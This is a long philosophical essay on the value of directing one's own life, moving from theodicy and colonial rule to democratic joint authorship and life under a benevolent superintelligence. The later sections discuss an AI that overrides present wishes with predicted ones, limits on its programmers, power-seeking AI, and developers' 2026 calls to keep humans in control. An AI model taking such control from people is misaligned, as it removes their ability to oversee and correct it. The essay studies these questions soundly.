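Many religious writers think that a good God would want people to direct their own lives to some extent. The Christian philosopher Richard Swinburne argues in *Is There a God?* (1996) that God, like a good father, delegates responsibility. He imagines a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but adds that he will watch the elder son's every move and step in as soon as the boy does anything wrong. The elder son could fairly reply that he would be happy to share his father's work, but can do so only if he is left to make his own judgements. Swinburne thinks a God who stepped in like this would keep for himself the important choice of what kind of world it is to be, and leave people to fill in the details.

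The father in this story has the same fault as the helper who tops up people's earnings to a guaranteed sum. His son can work hard, but the younger boy will be safe either way. Swinburne counts real responsibility as a great good for the person who has it, in addition to whatever she does with it, so he comes close to treating self-direction as a final good. But he most values choices that can benefit or harm other people and that shape the chooser's character. The nurse's decision to move city for a change of scene would matter much less. Whether so much responsibility could justify God in permitting terrible suffering is a further question.

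John Hick, another Christian philosopher, gives freedom a different role in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He says that critics who expect a good God to make people comfortable are treating human beings like pets. Parents want their children to develop good characters as well as enjoy themselves, and Hick thinks God wants the same for people. He argues that people living in God's obvious presence would be too overwhelmed to respond to him freely, so God created them at an "epistemic distance", in a world that can look as if there were no God.

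To explain why God didn't create people who already trusted him, Hick compares such a God to a hypnotist who makes a patient trust him by suggestion. The patient would feel that his trust was free, but the hypnotist would know that it wasn't genuine. Hick also thinks that goodness people have achieved by facing temptation is more valuable than goodness they were created with. He therefore values freedom as more than a tool, because genuine trust and virtue require it and God could not produce the same trust or virtue in another way. But on this account, freedom would have little value in a life that led to neither.

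Hick also expected God to bring everyone to himself in the end, in a life after death if necessary. In that case people have a great deal of control over how they reach God and how long they take, but little over whether they get there. Someone who resisted for longer would presumably need more time. If she wants to decide for herself whether she ends up with God, Hick's God leaves her less freedom than his distance suggests.

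Lougheed has suggested that if God stayed hidden, people could enjoy the benefits of his existence while feeling that they had as much privacy and independence as they would without him. This is right only if experiencing a good is worth as much as having it, and anyone who would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine has reason to reject that. By hiding, God might relieve people of pressure and so let them choose more freely, but he would not give them control over anything he had already arranged.

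### "It is not in heaven"

The Babylonian Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, contains a story in which people overrule a better-informed authority (Bava Metzia 59b). The rabbis are arguing about whether a certain kind of oven can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer says that it can't, and when his arguments fail to persuade the others, he calls on miracles. A carob tree moves, a stream flows backwards and the walls of the study house begin to lean. Finally a voice from heaven declares that the law always agrees with Rabbi Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua responds by quoting Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." Another rabbi explains that God has already given the Torah at Sinai, and that the Torah itself tells them to follow the majority. When someone later asks the prophet Elijah how God reacted, Elijah says that God laughed and said, "My children have defeated me."

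If the voice was right about the oven, the rabbis' authority is like the authority Darwall describes, because it doesn't depend on their knowing best. The story can also be read as saying that the majority's decision makes something the law, in which case the voice was no longer a source of law. On either reading, the rabbis claim, as a group, an authority that God gave them within a law that he wrote. They don't claim that it is good for people to shape their own future. The majority excommunicate Rabbi Eliezer, and disasters follow. The Talmud tells the story while discussing the harm people do with words, so it is as much a warning about how majorities treat dissenters as a celebration of self-government.

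Other rabbinic sources are about individuals and what they earn. Elsewhere in Bava Metzia, the rabbis discuss someone who is looking after another person's produce when it starts to spoil. Rav Kahana says he shouldn't sell it because people would rather have one measure of their own than nine of somebody else's. The medieval commentator Rashi adds that the owner loves it because he worked for it. People in this saying give up far more than those in the quiz experiment gave up to rely on themselves, but neither the saying nor the experiment shows that they are right to do so.

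According to a saying in the Jerusalem Talmud, someone who eats another person's food is ashamed to look him in the face. Later Jewish mystics developed this into the idea of the "bread of shame" to explain why God, who could have given people perfect happiness at once, put them in a world where they have to earn it. They answered that an unearned gift would shame its recipients. On this view, effort and choice are a means to happiness without shame. An almighty God could apparently have achieved the same thing by creating people who accept gifts gladly, as small children do.

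In *The Way of God*, the eighteenth-century rabbi Moses Hayyim Luzzatto gives a reason that avoids this objection. God wanted to give people the most perfect good they could receive, which is to be close to him and resemble him. God's perfection comes from himself, so to resemble him in this respect, people have to acquire their good qualities for themselves, and God can't do that for them. Luzzatto therefore treats being the source of one's own good as part of a perfect life, and not only as a means to it. But he is thinking of people who perfect themselves by keeping God's commandments. If the nurse ignored the commandments and chose her career and city entirely for herself, she would have directed her own life without gaining the good he describes.

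## Peoples governed well by outsiders

A controller could leave every private decision to the nurse and still take over the affairs she shares with other people. Suppose a foreign state peacefully replaces her country's government. The new officials are honest and competent, the hospitals improve, and she still chooses her own job, city and husband. But nobody in the country agreed to the change or can vote the officials out. If she has lost anything, it is her part in her people's self-determination.

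Real colonial rule was nothing like this. In the Congo Free State, King Leopold's officials held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of wild rubber, and up to half of the inhabitants died. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, asks whether colonial powers could have answered every objection to their rule by stopping such crimes. Some reformers thought so. In 1934, a French critic of forced labour explained that he wanted to purify colonisation because he accepted it in general. Imagining a just administration doesn't excuse anything actual colonisers did, but it lets us test whether he was wrong.

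### Mill's exception

Mill thought a good despot would ruin an advanced people, but he defended despotism over peoples he called barbarous. In *On Liberty*, he declares each individual sovereign over his own body and mind, then soon excludes children and whole societies that he considered to be in their childhood. He writes that despotism over "barbarians" is legitimate if it aims to improve them and succeeds. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he adds that they have no rights as a nation except a right to treatment that will prepare them to become one as soon as possible.

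Mill accordingly judged that, among Britain's possessions, Canada and Australia were ready for representative government and India was not. He thought a country under its own despots would get a good one only by rare accident, but a more advanced nation should be able to supply good despots constantly. He called rulers who didn't even aim at this "selfish usurpers". He had spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858, so he was also defending his former employer.

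Mill's exception follows from one part of his case for liberty. If freedom matters because it develops people, and despotism would develop some people faster, then those people should have a despot for a while. But this conflicts with his objection to the good despot, and he doesn't explain how Indians would learn self-government while excluded from it. Mill also held that a person's own way of life is best because it is his own, which applies to Indians as much as to the English.

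Mill's own description of foreign rulers makes the exception harder to defend. He says they can't tell how the population will react to a measure, depend on local informants without knowing whom to trust, and tend to trust those who are servile. Mill calls responsibility to the governed "the greatest of all securities for good government", but colonial officials are responsible to somebody else. He concluded that the only governments available to India were imperfect.

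The exception also lets the ruler decide when his subjects are ready, and he may have reasons to delay. Stilz allows temporary foreign rule where a people can't yet sustain institutions that protect basic rights, but would have an impartial international body, rather than the coloniser, make that judgement. Even with this safeguard, Mill's view of India would still fail his own test. He says liberty applies once people can be improved by free and equal discussion, and Indians were already publishing newspapers and petitioning Parliament when he wrote.

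### What a just foreign government would lack

Mill's doubts about foreign officials don't apply to the imagined administration, because it governs well. According to Stilz, the philosopher Allen Buchanan would find little wrong with it. Buchanan holds that a state may rule a population if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights and respects those rights in doing so. The state need not be democratic where democracy is unworkable or would endanger other rights. In his view, a people gains a claim to break away only when its government commits serious injustices.

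Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, argues that even benign colonial rule is wrong because it denies people equal and reciprocal terms of association. A colonial power can do this by imposing the association or by making all the rules once it exists, and most did both. Ypi compares colonial rule to a forced marriage, which suggests that governing kindly afterwards can't make up for the lack of agreement at the start.

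But hardly anyone has agreed to be governed by anyone. Valentini points out in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* that most Spaniards never consented to their present government, so if the wrong of colonialism lay in a lack of individual consent, Spain would now be wronging its own citizens as it once wronged the peoples of the Americas. Ypi could reply that the group's consent is what matters, but then a tyranny's refusal to be taken over would count even if its subjects longed for the takeover. Valentini thinks that groups matter morally only because they serve their members' interests.

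Valentini tests the remaining intuition by imagining that Sweden peacefully takes over Canada, governs it justly and gives Canadians equal political rights. Many people feel this would still be wrong. One explanation is that real takeovers are usually violent and predatory, so we have learned to condemn all takeovers, even imagined peaceful ones.

Examples from ordinary life make this explanation less convincing. Stilz says she would feel disrespected if a dean overruled her department's choice of a new colleague, even if the dean appointed the candidate she preferred. In *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, Renzo (2019) imagines that he and his wife disagree about how to raise their children and an outsider forces them to do it Renzo's way. Renzo gets what he wanted, but the outsider still wrongs him, because he and his wife had an interest in deciding together. Experience of conquest can't explain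 these reactions, though experience of meddling might.

Valentini accepts that taking over a reasonably just community may be wrong for a reason like this. But many colonised societies, like their colonisers, were probably not reasonably just, so Valentini doubts that colonialism involves a distinctive wrong of this kind. Renzo replies that a people can keep its claim to shape its own future even while a local tyrant is violating that claim. Similarly, if one hypnotist controls you and a stronger one takes over, the second hypnotist wrongs you too.

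### Affirming a government and being its author

Stilz argues that rule by outsiders is wrong because it alienates citizens. Citizens are "takers" of the benefits that institutions provide, but they are also "makers" who keep those institutions going by obeying laws, paying taxes and cooperating with officials. It is good for them to do this willingly, as part of a project they value, rather than because an alien power forces them to.

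The right to vote is not enough to secure a people's freedom to shape their own future. Stilz imagines that in 2011 France overthrew Libya's dictator, annexed the country and gave Libyans the same rights as French citizens. Libyans might still want a political community of their own. Ireland elected members of the British Parliament from 1801 until independence in 1922, yet many Irish people never came to see the union as theirs. Stilz compares them with a woman whose husband has stopped drinking and become loving. Even if he has changed completely, their past makes it reasonable for her to want to leave.

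This explains why people might be justified in demanding that even a just foreign government leave. But people can affirm institutions they don't direct. Stilz accepts that citizens can authentically support a government that isn't fully democratic, as long as it protects their basic rights and they can form and express dissenting opinions. If the nurse's compatriots grew fond of their foreign administrators, they would no longer be alienated, but they still wouldn't make any of the decisions. In Enoch's terms, Stilz describes a collective version of non-alienation, while the foreign administration takes away something closer to sovereignty.

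Renzo distinguishes a people that can act as a group from one that is also the author of what it does. He compares annexation to putting someone in a permanent coma, because the people no longer exists as a separate agent, and colonial rule to hypnosis. The colony's members still keep its institutions running, but another people wholly or partly decides what those institutions do. The colonising power also claims authority to do this, so the colony has no recognised right to object. By contrast, a country that signs a trade treaty because a gunboat is in its harbour has made its own decision, though under duress.

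A colonised people is more like a competent adult whose court-appointed guardian signs contracts in her name than like someone under hypnosis, because it usually knows very well what it would have decided. The adult can make up her own mind, but her decisions have no legal effect, so the guardian's good judgement wouldn't satisfy her.

### Joint authorship

Renzo assumes that people have an interest in shaping their lives together with others. Adam Lovett and Jake Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, try to explain why doing so would be good for each of them. They think an autonomous person is the author of her life, meaning that her life expresses her own intentions. Laws, taxes and public services are also part of her life, but she can only be their joint author, because being their sole author would take that role from everyone else.

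On their account, people have a joint intention to do something if three conditions hold:

1. Each person aims at the group's doing it.
2. Each plans to contribute, and their plans fit together.
3. Most are disposed to do their part if they think enough others will do theirs.

Suppose that by 1932 many Americans wanted to create a social security system together and voted for Franklin Roosevelt as a way to do it, each expecting enough others to join in. If their shared intention led to the law Congress passed in 1935, they were its joint authors. The good belongs to each citizen who took part, although none could have had it alone. Lovett and Zuehl reject the view that "The People" is an agent with its own will, because they find it mysterious why such an agent's autonomy would be good for any particular person.

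To show that this good differs from having no master, Lovett and Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity writes an algorithm for perfectly just legislation. A country enters its current social conditions and receives its laws. Nobody rules anybody else, because everyone is equally powerless. Lovett and Zuehl think an unjust society would have strong reasons to adopt the algorithm but would lose something by doing so. Not everyone will feel this loss. Kolodny thinks that rigid constitutions written by people long dead are a problem only because of their effects. For those who do feel it, the case is like the nurse's lucky life, because the loss remains even though there is no ruler.

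Joint authorship also requires real alternatives. In another of their examples, a country elects a right-wing party, but a foreign power would have launched a coup if the Communists had won. Lovett and Zuehl think this impairs the people's authorship, even though the foreign power did nothing. The voters resemble Frankfurt's Jones, and the foreign power resembles Black. A benevolent administration that let its subjects govern themselves but was ready to reverse their mistakes would leave them in a similar position.

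### One vote among millions

The most obvious objection to this account is that a citizen's vote almost never changes anything. Suppose ten million people vote on whether to build a railway, and six million are in favour. If any one voter had changed her mind, the railway would still have gone ahead. If a million and one of its supporters had voted against it, it would have failed. The result therefore depended on the voters as a group but not on any one of them, so a people can steer its future even when no single member does.

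Lovett and Zuehl accept that no citizen controls the result, but deny that she needs to. When ten people carry a piano that eight could manage, any one of them could let go without the piano falling, yet each helps to carry it. A vote for the winning side contributes to the result in the same way. To the objection that one contribution in a country of 300 million is too small to be worth anything, they reply that a citizen's authorship depends on how much the *shared* intention affects policy, and an intention that millions share can affect it a great deal.

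But if sharing authorship with millions of people doesn't dilute it, why should the nurse object to a national vote on whom she marries? Lovett and Zuehl answer that she would often lose, and that her authorship would not be secure even when she won, because she would have lost if she had wanted someone else. This is a good reason to keep marriage private, but it makes individual control part of the account again. It matters to the nurse that a different choice by her would have led to a different marriage, and no citizen has that power over national law. Her share in self-government may be a real good, but it lacks this control, which is part of what makes self-direction valuable in private life. A just foreign administration therefore probably takes less from her than a benefactor who chooses her husband and career.

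Some citizens also lose less than others under outside rule. People who lose a vote aren't authors of the winning policy. Lovett and Zuehl point out that they may have won earlier votes, and that people who disagree about how much to spend on a national health service can still be joint authors of its existence. But members of a permanent minority have little joint authorship to lose when foreigners take over.

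### Judging governments by their results

Some philosophers deny that citizens have any such claim to a share in power. Richard Arneson argues that a vote, unlike a decision about one's own life, is a share of power over other people. He thinks nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them leads to better results, so the legitimate government is the one that performs best. Jason Brennan, who defends giving more political power to the knowledgeable, compares voters to a jury. A defendant is entitled to competent jurors, and the value jurors place on taking part would not excuse their incompetence. If the foreign administration governs better than the nurse's compatriots would, neither argument gives them grounds to remove it.

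It is hard to argue directly from the value of running one's own life to the value of self-government, because voting gives people power over others. When people vote for a new road, others lose their gardens. But foreign administrators also have power over others, and they don't have to live with the results. Citizens also have a personal stake in what they decide, unlike jurors, who decide a stranger's fate. These differences give citizens some claim to take part in government, but not to govern badly in ways that harm others.

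Arneson's test also leaves open what counts as a good result. If it is good for people to make their laws together, a government that excludes them does worse in that respect, and we have to weigh this loss against whatever it does better. The loss would clearly matter less than preventing famine or massacre. In the imagined case, where the hospitals are only somewhat better, it could outweigh the benefit.

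Defenders of rule by the knowledgeable also cite evidence that many voters know little about politics and reason about it as partisans. Lovett and Zuehl accept that ignorant and irrational voters get much less of the good of self-government, just as the nurse couldn't steer her career by choosing among sealed envelopes. So the evidence supports Brennan by suggesting both that voters govern worse than experts would and that they have less to lose by handing over power. But it is also a reason to inform voters better, which could improve their decisions and make those decisions more fully their own.

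### Voting to stay

Some territories have voted to remain part of the state that took them over. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. According to Stilz, 93% voted for statehood in the 1959 referendum. Stilz concludes that this support, together with reasonably just government, removed any reason to restore Hawaii's independence. This conclusion is hasty, because voters could choose only between statehood and remaining a territory, not independence, and Native Hawaiians were by then a minority of the population.

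New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, offers a better test because its voters could choose independence. In referendums, 56.7% voted against it in 2018 and 53.3% in 2020. In a third referendum in 2021, 96.5% voted against it, but most supporters of independence boycotted the vote and turnout was only about 44%, so the result is much weaker evidence of what people wanted than the first two. According to official figures, 96.77% of voters in Crimea's 2014 referendum favoured joining Russia, but Renzo notes that Russian troops had already taken control of the peninsula and that observers widely consider the result unreliable.

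Voters who freely choose to stay with a larger country are settling their own political future, much as the nurse would be if she hired a benefactor whom she could dismiss. Their choice therefore doesn't count against the value of collective self-determination. They may value self-government highly and still care more about security, money or their ties to that country. The vote does count against the idea that every people needs its own state to be self-governing.

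It is harder to say whose decision it was. If France had annexed Libya and then held a referendum across both countries, French voters could have approved the union on their own, even though every Libyan had a vote. Counting only the territory's votes avoids that result, but leaves the question of whether to count people who settled there under foreign rule. Nor does one vote settle the matter for later generations. New Caledonians could vote again two years after their first referendum, whereas Hawaii has no legal right to leave the United States on its own. A child born in Honolulu the day after the statehood vote had no part in that choice, and any say she has had in Hawaii's future has come from later elections.

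## Living under a benevolent superintelligence

Even under foreign rule, people keep their country running by paying taxes, obeying laws and staffing hospitals. A superintelligence that is far more capable than any human, cares about people and never misjudges what is good for them could run the country without their help. Nurses could still work if they wanted to, but hospitals would no longer need them.

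One objection to living under a benevolent superintelligence is that we would have a master. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account of freedom to such an AI. He quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said that if we're lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow thinks the pets of kind owners are still pets, so an AI that could interfere in our choices as it wished would make us unfree however friendly it was. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares this AI with God and suggests that being dominated by it might not be so bad. Believers who are glad to live under God already accept a power they can't check. But nobody chose to create God, whereas some people would choose to build the AI, and everyone else could complain that they weren't asked.

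Yudkowsky raises a different objection, which would apply even to a machine that never gave anyone an order.

### Aslan and the Minds

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its people are healthy, beautiful and free from want, and they usually live about four hundred years. Superintelligences called Minds run their largest ships and habitats. Yudkowsky thinks the Culture has the same flaw as C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch. Aslan gathers and leads the army before the children arrive, and then defeats the witch himself. Yudkowsky says the story would make more sense without Aslan, because the children could have led the army.

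His argument can be set out in steps:

1. The Minds can do everything important in the Culture better and faster than its people can.
2. So the people's efforts make no important difference, even if the Minds never meddle with them.
3. People with human emotions need their efforts to make a difference.
4. So they would be better off with the same health, wealth and freedom but no Minds around them.

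Yudkowsky imagines a reader objecting that the Minds provide the wealth and technology, so nobody could remove them and keep those benefits. He answers that this reader has admitted the Minds are a necessary evil. This is fair, because something can be worth accepting and still be a real loss.

Unlike the first step, the second assumes that the Mind would intervene if the nurse failed. If it could cure her patient but would never intervene, his recovery would still depend on her. A Mind that cared about the patient would intervene, since it would be monstrous to let him die so that she could feel needed. Her efforts are therefore unimportant as much because the Minds are kind as because they are able to do her work. This applies less to projects whose failure would hurt nobody else, such as learning a difficult cello piece.

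Yudkowsky is concerned about people alive now who might prefer to remain "the main characters". He doesn't object to smarter minds existing. He believes the universe already contains far greater minds than ours, and he would like humans to grow into such minds gradually. He also accepts that future people could have a different emotional makeup and not mind being overshadowed.

That phrase combines two wishes. The nurse may want to direct her own life, and she may also want humanity to be the most important species. One reader of the essay replied that they would never be the main character anyway, and asked, "why should I care?" This is a good reply to the wish for importance, since almost everyone already lives in a world where other people decide the largest events. But it doesn't answer the wish to direct one's own life, and people may also value belonging to a humanity that makes its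 own future.

### Being useful and having a say

In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes a society that gives its people a good deal of formal power. Nothing is compulsory. Anyone can propose a referendum on any issue, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. When the Culture faced a war, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and those that voted against fighting declared themselves neutral. Individuals can also leave, though they lose access to the Culture's technology.

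Other details suggest that people's power is limited. Machines usually carry out the decisions, and humans serve mainly as liaison officers. Even the most arrogant ships, Banks writes, "at least pretend to listen" when their guests ask for more parkland or a detour to see an exploding star. He describes humans on these ships as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

Banks also thinks that people hate to feel useless. The Culture can adjust how much supervision its factories need to match the number of people who want the work. It also helps less advanced civilisations, which lets its citizens feel useful vicariously. *Amputation of Destiny* dismisses such roles because any Mind could perform them better and almost instantly. The Culture might also run out of people to rescue.

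People can have a say without being useful, however. A retired woman may have no job that needs doing and still decide where to live and how to vote. If the Minds always obeyed the referendums, the Culture's people would be in her position, having lost much of their usefulness but less of their self-direction. If the Minds only pretended to listen, people would have lost their self-direction as well.

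Several of Yudkowsky's readers would accept the Minds. One asked to be sent to the Culture and suggested that anyone who couldn't find meaning there should modify themselves. Another argued that humans need the Minds because ambitious people have destroyed earlier civilisations and would do so again. A third said that we call a plumber when a tap breaks without worrying about our self-reliance. This reader thought we want responsibility only for our ultimate goals. Others said that people climb mountains they could reach by helicopter, and still hold chess tournaments although computers play better.

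A more general criticism was that Yudkowsky had only described his own tastes, which might be unusual. He replied that he didn't see how else to argue about ultimate values except by sharing the images that call up a preference. This is reasonable, but it leaves unsupported the third step, which is a claim about what people in general need. The comments at least show that not everyone feels this need.

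### Acting on what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a way to build a very powerful AI without making it humanity's ruler. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision, but in Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is for box B.

The AI would make corrections like this for everyone. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where these improved wishes agreed strongly enough, and leave options open where it couldn't predict what people would decide. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point. If the improved wishes were for a different system or none at all, the AI would replace itself or shut down.

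One of his stated aims is to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny". People's present decisions would have some influence from the beginning, and their direct votes would take over as they became wiser. He considers it an advantage that humanity would never hand its future to an external god, "even a humane external god", though he adds that doing so would be better than being dead. He therefore values self-direction, but less than survival.

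Human beings would supply the AI's goals, so it would be less external than a god with goals of its own, but they still wouldn't make the decision. Suppose a government could predict every vote in a referendum and acted on the prediction instead of holding the referendum. The citizens would get the result they would have voted for without having made the decision themselves. Yudkowsky's AI goes further, because it might do something that most people would vote against today. In Enoch's terms, it would offer humanity non-alienation immediately and sovereignty later.

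The plan to introduce voting later resembles Mill's defence of temporary despotism over peoples he considered unready to govern themselves, though the AI would lack a colonial power's selfish reasons for delay. The plan's test of readiness is awkward because people's votes would become decisive once their decisions largely matched their predicted wishes. If the AI could already predict those wishes, people would gain control at about the point when their votes would no longer change the result.

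People would still make real decisions when their values didn't settle the answer. A nurse's values, for example, may not settle whether she should teach or stay on the ward. How much people decided would therefore depend on how predictable they are when they know more and think better, which nobody knows.

Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of accepting a solution from outside. He answered that the AI would give people breathing space to grow up. He added that its programmers and donors are human, so in an abstract sense humanity would be solving its own problems. The first answer is better than the second. If three neighbours built a machine to run their street, the street wouldn't be governing itself just because the builders lived there.

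### Whose values, and could she accept them?

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe offers two questions for judging whether acting on a person's improved wishes is paternalism. They apply when someone overrules a person because her judgement about what matters seems mistaken. The first is whether the standard used to judge her mistaken comes from her own values, as they would be under better conditions. The second is whether she could come to accept that standard by thinking it over.

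In Ben-Moshe's main example, a riding accident leaves Mr. R. paralysed from the neck down. A few days later, while mentally competent, he asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had considered this possibility and told his wife that he would never prefer death. An intern wants to refuse his request because she thinks the trauma has separated him from the values he has long lived by. Ben-Moshe contrasts her with a physician who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's wishes because society thinks such religious beliefs are mistaken.

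The table combines his two questions. He calls the paternalism internal, in one sense or the other, when the answer is yes.

| Where the standard comes from | The person could accept it after reflection | The person could not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Her own values under better conditions | Mr. R. recovers from the shock and agrees that he wants to live | Her ideal self wants things that she could never recognise as her own |
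| Other people's values | A patient comes to share the values his society applied to him | A Jehovah's Witness would reject the transfusion however long he thought |

Ben-Moshe thinks the top-left case is the easiest to justify, though he doesn't claim that it is justified overall. He still calls it paternalism because the intern overrides what Mr. R. now wants.

Yudkowsky's AI could fit more than one of these categories. Yudkowsky measures how far an improved wish is from a person's present self. She would readily agree with a short-distance wish if someone explained it, but she would need a long education before agreeing with a medium-distance one, and she would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. Acting on long-distance wishes would be external in Ben-Moshe's second sense, even though the wishes were developed from her own mind.

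Yudkowsky is also wary of acting on the wishes of our distant future selves. If they turned out to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand, he thinks that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

The AI would also combine the wishes of all humanity, so if the nurse's own improved wishes were in the minority, it would overrule her on the basis of other people's values. Christian Rovner, another of Yudkowsky's questioners, was uncomfortable with this, and Yudkowsky accepted that a predicted majority might coerce a minority. He preferred to start with everyone's combined wishes because humanity could later move from a collective system to an individual one, but not the other way round. That reason supports a cautious design, but it would be little comfort to the nurse if she were in the minority, because to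 her the AI would still be either an external paternalist or the agent of a majority that had never voted.

Ben-Moshe thinks doctors who override a patient for his own sake should talk with him at length. If Mr. R. has worked through his shock and still wants to die, the doctors should concede that this may be what he really values. Yudkowsky has an equally strict rule for human friends. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky relaxes the rule for the AI because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling, faults a good AI wouldn't have. But if Darwall is right that a person's authority over her life doesn't depend on who knows best, better predictions don't remove the reason for the rule.

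Yudkowsky also thinks the AI shouldn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies. He writes that humanity needs a system "that will shut up and help". The AI's silence might protect people's independent thinking, but it would also take away their best chance to recognise its reasons as their own, or to find out that it had misunderstood what they wanted.

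### Who chooses the method of prediction?

Before the AI can predict anything, someone has to decide what counts as knowing more or being a better person, and whose minds to start from, including whether to count infants or chimpanzees. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers would make these choices and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Different starting methods might lead to different final systems, each best by its own standard. He is content with this as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

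He proposes limits on the programmers' power. They may switch the AI off before the final step but may not steer it once it is running. They should get about three attempts, so that they can't keep trying until they like the result. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

Yudkowsky worries that even a good future would shock the judge, as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. If the judge rejected that future out of shock, people today would keep their power over the future by denying later generations a world they might have been glad to have. If the judge approved it, billions of people would be relying on one person's opinion of wishes they didn't yet have.

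Ben-Moshe warns paternalists to keep asking whether they are projecting their own values onto the person they claim to help. The nurse's husband can test a claim about what she really wants against years of knowing her, but nobody has comparable knowledge for testing a claim about what humanity would want after centuries of growth. The claim that the AI keeps humanity in charge is therefore weakest at the start, when a small group chooses the method and everyone else has to trust their choice. Yudkowsky would let the programmers or the Last Judge stop the project, but a public vote before it began would give more people a say in the decision.

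### Purpose when effort is unnecessary

Even if people kept the final say, they might have little reason to do anything. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which machines can do all useful work and have also removed the practical reasons for much of what people do in their free time. Nobody needs to exercise if a drug has the same effect, or to shop if an AI knows their taste better than they do. A robot might look after children better than their parents could.

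Bostrom thinks some purposes could survive. People could adopt goals that require their own effort, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Other people's wishes can also create a purpose. If the nurse's daughter wants her mother to play the cello at her wedding, a better performance by a machine won't fulfill that wish.

These purposes are like the process goods in Pugh's concerto example, since nobody else can supply them. They partly answer Yudkowsky's complaint, because people's efforts can matter even when survival doesn't depend on them. But having a purpose isn't the same as directing one's life. A benefactor could keep the nurse absorbed in games it chose for her, whereas someone who never needed to work could decide for herself how to spend four hundred years. If the nurse didn't need to work, she might even have more to decide, because rent and the hospital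 rota would no longer determine so much of her week. She would lose self-direction only if she handed those new decisions to the machine too, or if it took them from her.

### When the wish to steer becomes a wish to control everything

People who want to keep control of the future also need to say how much of it they want to control. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith examines a view he finds in Yudkowsky's work, that neither nature nor intelligence can be trusted by itself to produce anything good. This distrust can lead people to conclude that those with the right values must take control of everything. Carlsmith's example is the writer Scott Alexander, who concluded that only a "Gardener over the entire universe" could stop ruthless competition from destroying what humans value, though he recognised that such central control risks producing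 a Stalin.

Carlsmith shares much of this concern about AI, but he notes that people call a power-seeking AI greedy and relentless even though, on a simple version of their outlook, any sufficiently capable agent would seek power, and humans should too. The AI's only fault would then be that its values differ from ours. Carlsmith thinks this outlook makes it easy to forget what people have learned from tyranny about pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances.

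His worry doesn't count against the nurse's wish to run her own life, since she can choose her own job without choosing her neighbour's. It is more serious for humanity as a whole, because "our future" might include other species, later generations, new kinds of minds and distant galaxies. If people living now insisted on deciding the future for all of them, they would become outside controllers themselves, and they might not be benevolent.

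Yudkowsky's own proposal runs into this difficulty, because keeping everybody a main character would require something with the power to stop anyone from becoming too capable, and people would have to live under that power. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* pointed out that if humans could grow into Minds, somebody would want to do it immediately and would overshadow everyone else. Yudkowsky suggested that a single controlling system could fence off people who grew too fast, or slow down their experience of time. Another reader asked whether that system would allow people to create the Culture, and which textbooks it would ban.

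### What AI developers said in 2026

By late 2026, leading AI companies were calling human control a goal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for preserving "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

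Altman and Brockman's position doesn't conflict with Yudkowsky's view that a humane god is better than death, because they compare loss of control with never building superintelligence, not with extinction. They also apply their point to a machine with good aims. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even "perfectly aligned AI" may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. Nobody would need to correct an AI that was perfectly aligned, so Altman and Brockman either doubt that people could confirm its alignment or think control matters for its own sake.

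Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave both kinds of reason in a memo quoted by The Decoder, writing that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" as well as "dangerous". They also wrote that a key role for people would be "deciding what is worth doing". People would then still choose the goals even if machines did most of the work, which is roughly what the reader who mentioned the plumber wanted.

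Constantin notes that the November statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, and what would happen if a company didn't. Until somebody settles these questions, the statement is more a set of values than a plan.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. These safety reasons would not apply to a superintelligence that everyone knew to be safe and kind.

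Developers also have to decide how far an AI should defer to a single user. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says they should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should generally put her autonomy ahead of its concern for her welfare. This is close to Feinberg's view of personal sovereignty. A superintelligence that followed the same rule would warn the nurse that her year away from the ward is risky and then let her take it, but the rule wouldn't stop it from making her work on the ward unnecessary.

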